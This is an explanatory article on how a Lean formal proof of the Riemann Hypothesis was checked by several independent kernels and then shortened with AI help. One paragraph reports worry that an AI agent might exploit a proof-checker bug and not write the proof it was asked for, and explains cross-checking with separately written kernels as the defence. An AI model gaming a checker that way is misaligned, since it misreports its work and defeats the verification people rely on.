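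Mathlib itself could also have contained a hidden change, so Sutherland compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in the build with the official copies and found them byte-for-byte identical.

### Several kernels and one raw proof

For the final check, a program exports the finished proof as plain data, a 61.6-gigabyte list of definitions, statements and proof steps. A kernel checks this list without running any of the original code, so malicious code in the source files could not interfere. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that people who compiled the release separately obtained the same export.

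Sutherland's log shows how quickly the checks finished on 20 November. Some ran on the export and others on the compiled files.

| Check | Finished (UTC) | Running time, where given |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Compilation of every file | 16:43 | |
| Second pass through Lean's kernel | about 18:17 | |
| nanoda, a kernel written in Rust | 19:05 | 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, a kernel with a proof of its own correctness | 21:19 | 3 minutes on 64 threads |
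| lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean | about 21:55 | |

Lean's official kernel was still checking the full export at that point, because it can use only one thread. The communities published their certification at 13:55 the next day.

A kernel can work this fast because it checks each declaration (a single definition or theorem) using only the declarations cited in it, without having to follow the whole argument. con-leche checked 1,468,418 declarations at about 7,500 a second, while a person reading one a minute without stopping would need nearly three years.

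Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding kernel bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has not seen an agent do this unprompted, but AI did find several bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Checking a proof with several kernels reduces this risk because kernels written separately, in different languages, are unlikely to share a bug.

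Using several kernels helps less if the fault is in Lean's logic, which they all share. To address this, Breitner supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that every set of declarations it accepts has a consistent interpretation in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. So if set theory is consistent and the computer runs con-leche correctly, con-leche can't accept a proof of a false statement.

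The last condition is a limitation because con-leche is written in Lean, whose compiler may have faults. As de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Breitner addressed this by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proving that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, relies on a different compiler, which is very unlikely to have the same fault. Some circularity remains, since Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. A serious bug in that kernel could in principle undermine the guarantee, so the acceptance by unrelated kernels such as nanoda still matters.

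Some runs were inconclusive. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean at the time returned no verdict because they didn't support one unusual type definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it. lean4lean reached its default computation limit in five files, but accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

### Deleting what nothing uses

After the proof was certified, people tried to make it smaller. A community project called rh-trim looked for dead code, which is code that the final theorems do not depend on. Software can find it by starting from those theorems and following the dependency graph. According to Jay, rh-trim could remove at most about 8% of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled.

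The small saving fits the structure of the files. The treemap shows that every file except the last is imported by at least one other, contrary to a Hacker News report of 204 files that nothing refers to. Deleting dead code removes only what the proof's current plan doesn't need and can't change the plan itself, so about 16 million lines would have remained even if everything had worked.

Jay doesn't explain why the trimmed version failed to compile. A likely reason is that the source files need more than the finished proof does. Commands that search for proof steps may depend on notation or settings that don't appear in the finished proof. A tool that examines only that proof would classify them as dead, and the search would fail without them.

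### Simplifying across file boundaries

Sernau has only briefly described how the short version was made. The first step was to unfold definitions, replacing each name with what it stands for, which turned layers of files into one long, flat proof. Sernau and Claude then looked for simplifications, which could now cross the old boundaries between files, and folded the result back into definitions and lemmas.

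In an invented example, again set in the guesthouse, a twin room costs twice the price of a bed. Two guests split the bill, each paying half, rounded down to a whole number. One file covers prices, another covers splitting bills, and a third proves that the guests together pay the full amount.

```lean
-- Price.lean
def twin (bed : Nat) : Nat := 2 * bed

theorem twin_even (bed : Nat) : twin bed % 2 = 0 := by
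  unfold twin; omega

-- Share.lean
def share (bill : Nat) : Nat := bill / 2

theorem share_exact (bill : Nat) (h : bill % 2 = 0) :
    share bill + share bill = bill := by
  unfold share; omega

-- Main.lean
theorem guests_pay (bed : Nat) :
    share (twin bed) + share (twin bed) = twin bed :=
  share_exact (twin bed) (twin_even bed)
```

Each of the first two files has a lemma that looks necessary. In `Share.lean`, `share_exact` applies only to even bills, because rounding loses money on odd ones. `Price.lean` therefore needs `twin_even`, which shows that the price of a twin room is even. The command `omega` proves simple facts about whole numbers.

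If we unfold both definitions in the last theorem, it becomes

2 × bed / 2 + 2 × bed / 2 = 2 × bed.

Doubling and halving cancel, so each guest simply pays the price of a bed. Odd bills never arise, and the proof no longer needs either lemma:

```lean
theorem guests_pay (bed : Nat) :
    share (twin bed) + share (twin bed) = twin bed := by
  unfold share twin; omega
```

An author could make the proof compact again by stating the useful discovery, that `share (twin bed)` equals `bed`, as a new lemma for other files to cite.

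A tool like rh-trim would have kept both lemmas, because the original `guests_pay` uses them. Shortening one proof at a time while preserving each lemma's statement, as ProofOptimizer did with the olympiad proofs, would also have kept them. The lemmas exist only because of where the author split the work into two files. In the Riemann proof, only the five final statements had to stay the same, so everything between them and Mathlib could be changed in this way.

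The whole proof can't be unfolded at once. If each definition in a chain of 20 mentions the previous one twice, fully unfolding the last produces more than half a million copies of the first. Sernau must have unfolded selected stretches, or unfolded them only partway, but has not said how the team chose them or how long the flat text became. When asked, Sernau said it wasn't possible to reveal much about the specific methods.

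Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Sernau's example is that the short proof avoids a group of results connected with Vandiver's conjecture, a problem in algebraic number theory. Unfolding could not produce this change, just as deleting lines could not turn the induction proof of `swap` into a reference to a library theorem. Nobody outside the team can tell how much of the reduction came from new arguments and how much from simplification.

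### Two shorter editions

Sernau's team released a compact edition, written to be as short as possible, and a readable one with explanations and a guide to the structure. According to Jay, Claude wrote all the Lean code and documentation, while the people mostly gave direction and suggestions.

| | Original | Readable edition | Compact edition |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Files | 175,187 | 801 | 792 |
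| Lines of code | about 15 million | 300,000 | 76,000 |
| All lines | 17.4 million | 477,000 | 113,000 |

Rubinstein confirms the figures of 76,000 and 300,000, but counts 794 files in the compact edition. Sernau's figure of 15 million probably leaves out blank lines.

The widely reported reduction of 99.56% compares all the lines of the original with only the code of the compact edition. Comparing code with code gives about 99.5%, which means the proof shrank by a factor of about 200. Comparing all lines gives 99.35%, a factor of about 150. The average file grew from 99 lines in the original to 143 in the compact edition.

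A model with a million-token window could read the compact edition at once only without the comments. The 76,000 lines of code come to about 912,000 tokens, as estimated in the first section. With comments, the edition has about 95,000 non-blank lines, or 1.14 million tokens at the same rate.

Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine. Sutherland's build must have been faster, since it finished by 16:43 on the day of the release. The new version takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 cores and 24 gigabytes of memory, if Mathlib is already compiled, so many more people can check it. Its licence also lets anyone modify and redistribute it, whereas Alpöge's release had no licence.

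The reduction was this large partly because Alpöge had not tried to keep the original proof short. After the release, Alpöge wrote, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". A user called jychang told Jay's readers that, by the time Anthropic's version appeared, a single GPT-6.2 Sol agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan had rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate the whole proof would have taken about 50,000 lines. The remaining 30% might have been the hardest part, but the attempt suggests that large reductions did not require a method only Anthropic had.

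### Checking the new proof and reading it

The kernels could check the new version without reference to the old one, as with any shortened Lean proof. Rubinstein finished checking the compact edition on 26 November, one day after its release. Every file compiled, and the five theorems still depended only on the standard axioms. Comparator confirmed that the theorems match the challenge, and six kernels accepted the proof in a five-hour run. Rubinstein's computers didn't allow the sandbox normally used for this test, but Sutherland ran the test with the sandbox and got the same result.

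The file that defines the statements is identical in the old and new releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found small differences in some of the lower-level definitions. Nobody had formally proved that the versions are equivalent. Artificial Wasteland compiled the same 32 theorems about the statements against both versions, and all of them held, which is reassuring but doesn't prove equivalence. Each release has passed its own comparison with the Mathlib version it uses, so neither release's validity depends on the other.

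The short version came out without a paper, and according to its documentation, no mathematician had read it from beginning to end. Jay estimates that it corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, but that estimate uses the 250,000-page figure that Alpöge had already withdrawn. With 60,000 pages instead, the same method gives about 310 pages. That is probably too low, because the short version likely fits more mathematics into each line than the original did.

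People have begun to write accounts for human readers. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It covers only ζ and derives the Riemann hypothesis from the main upper bound on sums over primes. It reduces that bound to 13 hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) followed on 2 December. It gives a short derivation based partly on Sernau's version and also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Both accounts still depend on the Lean code for the hardest part of the argument.
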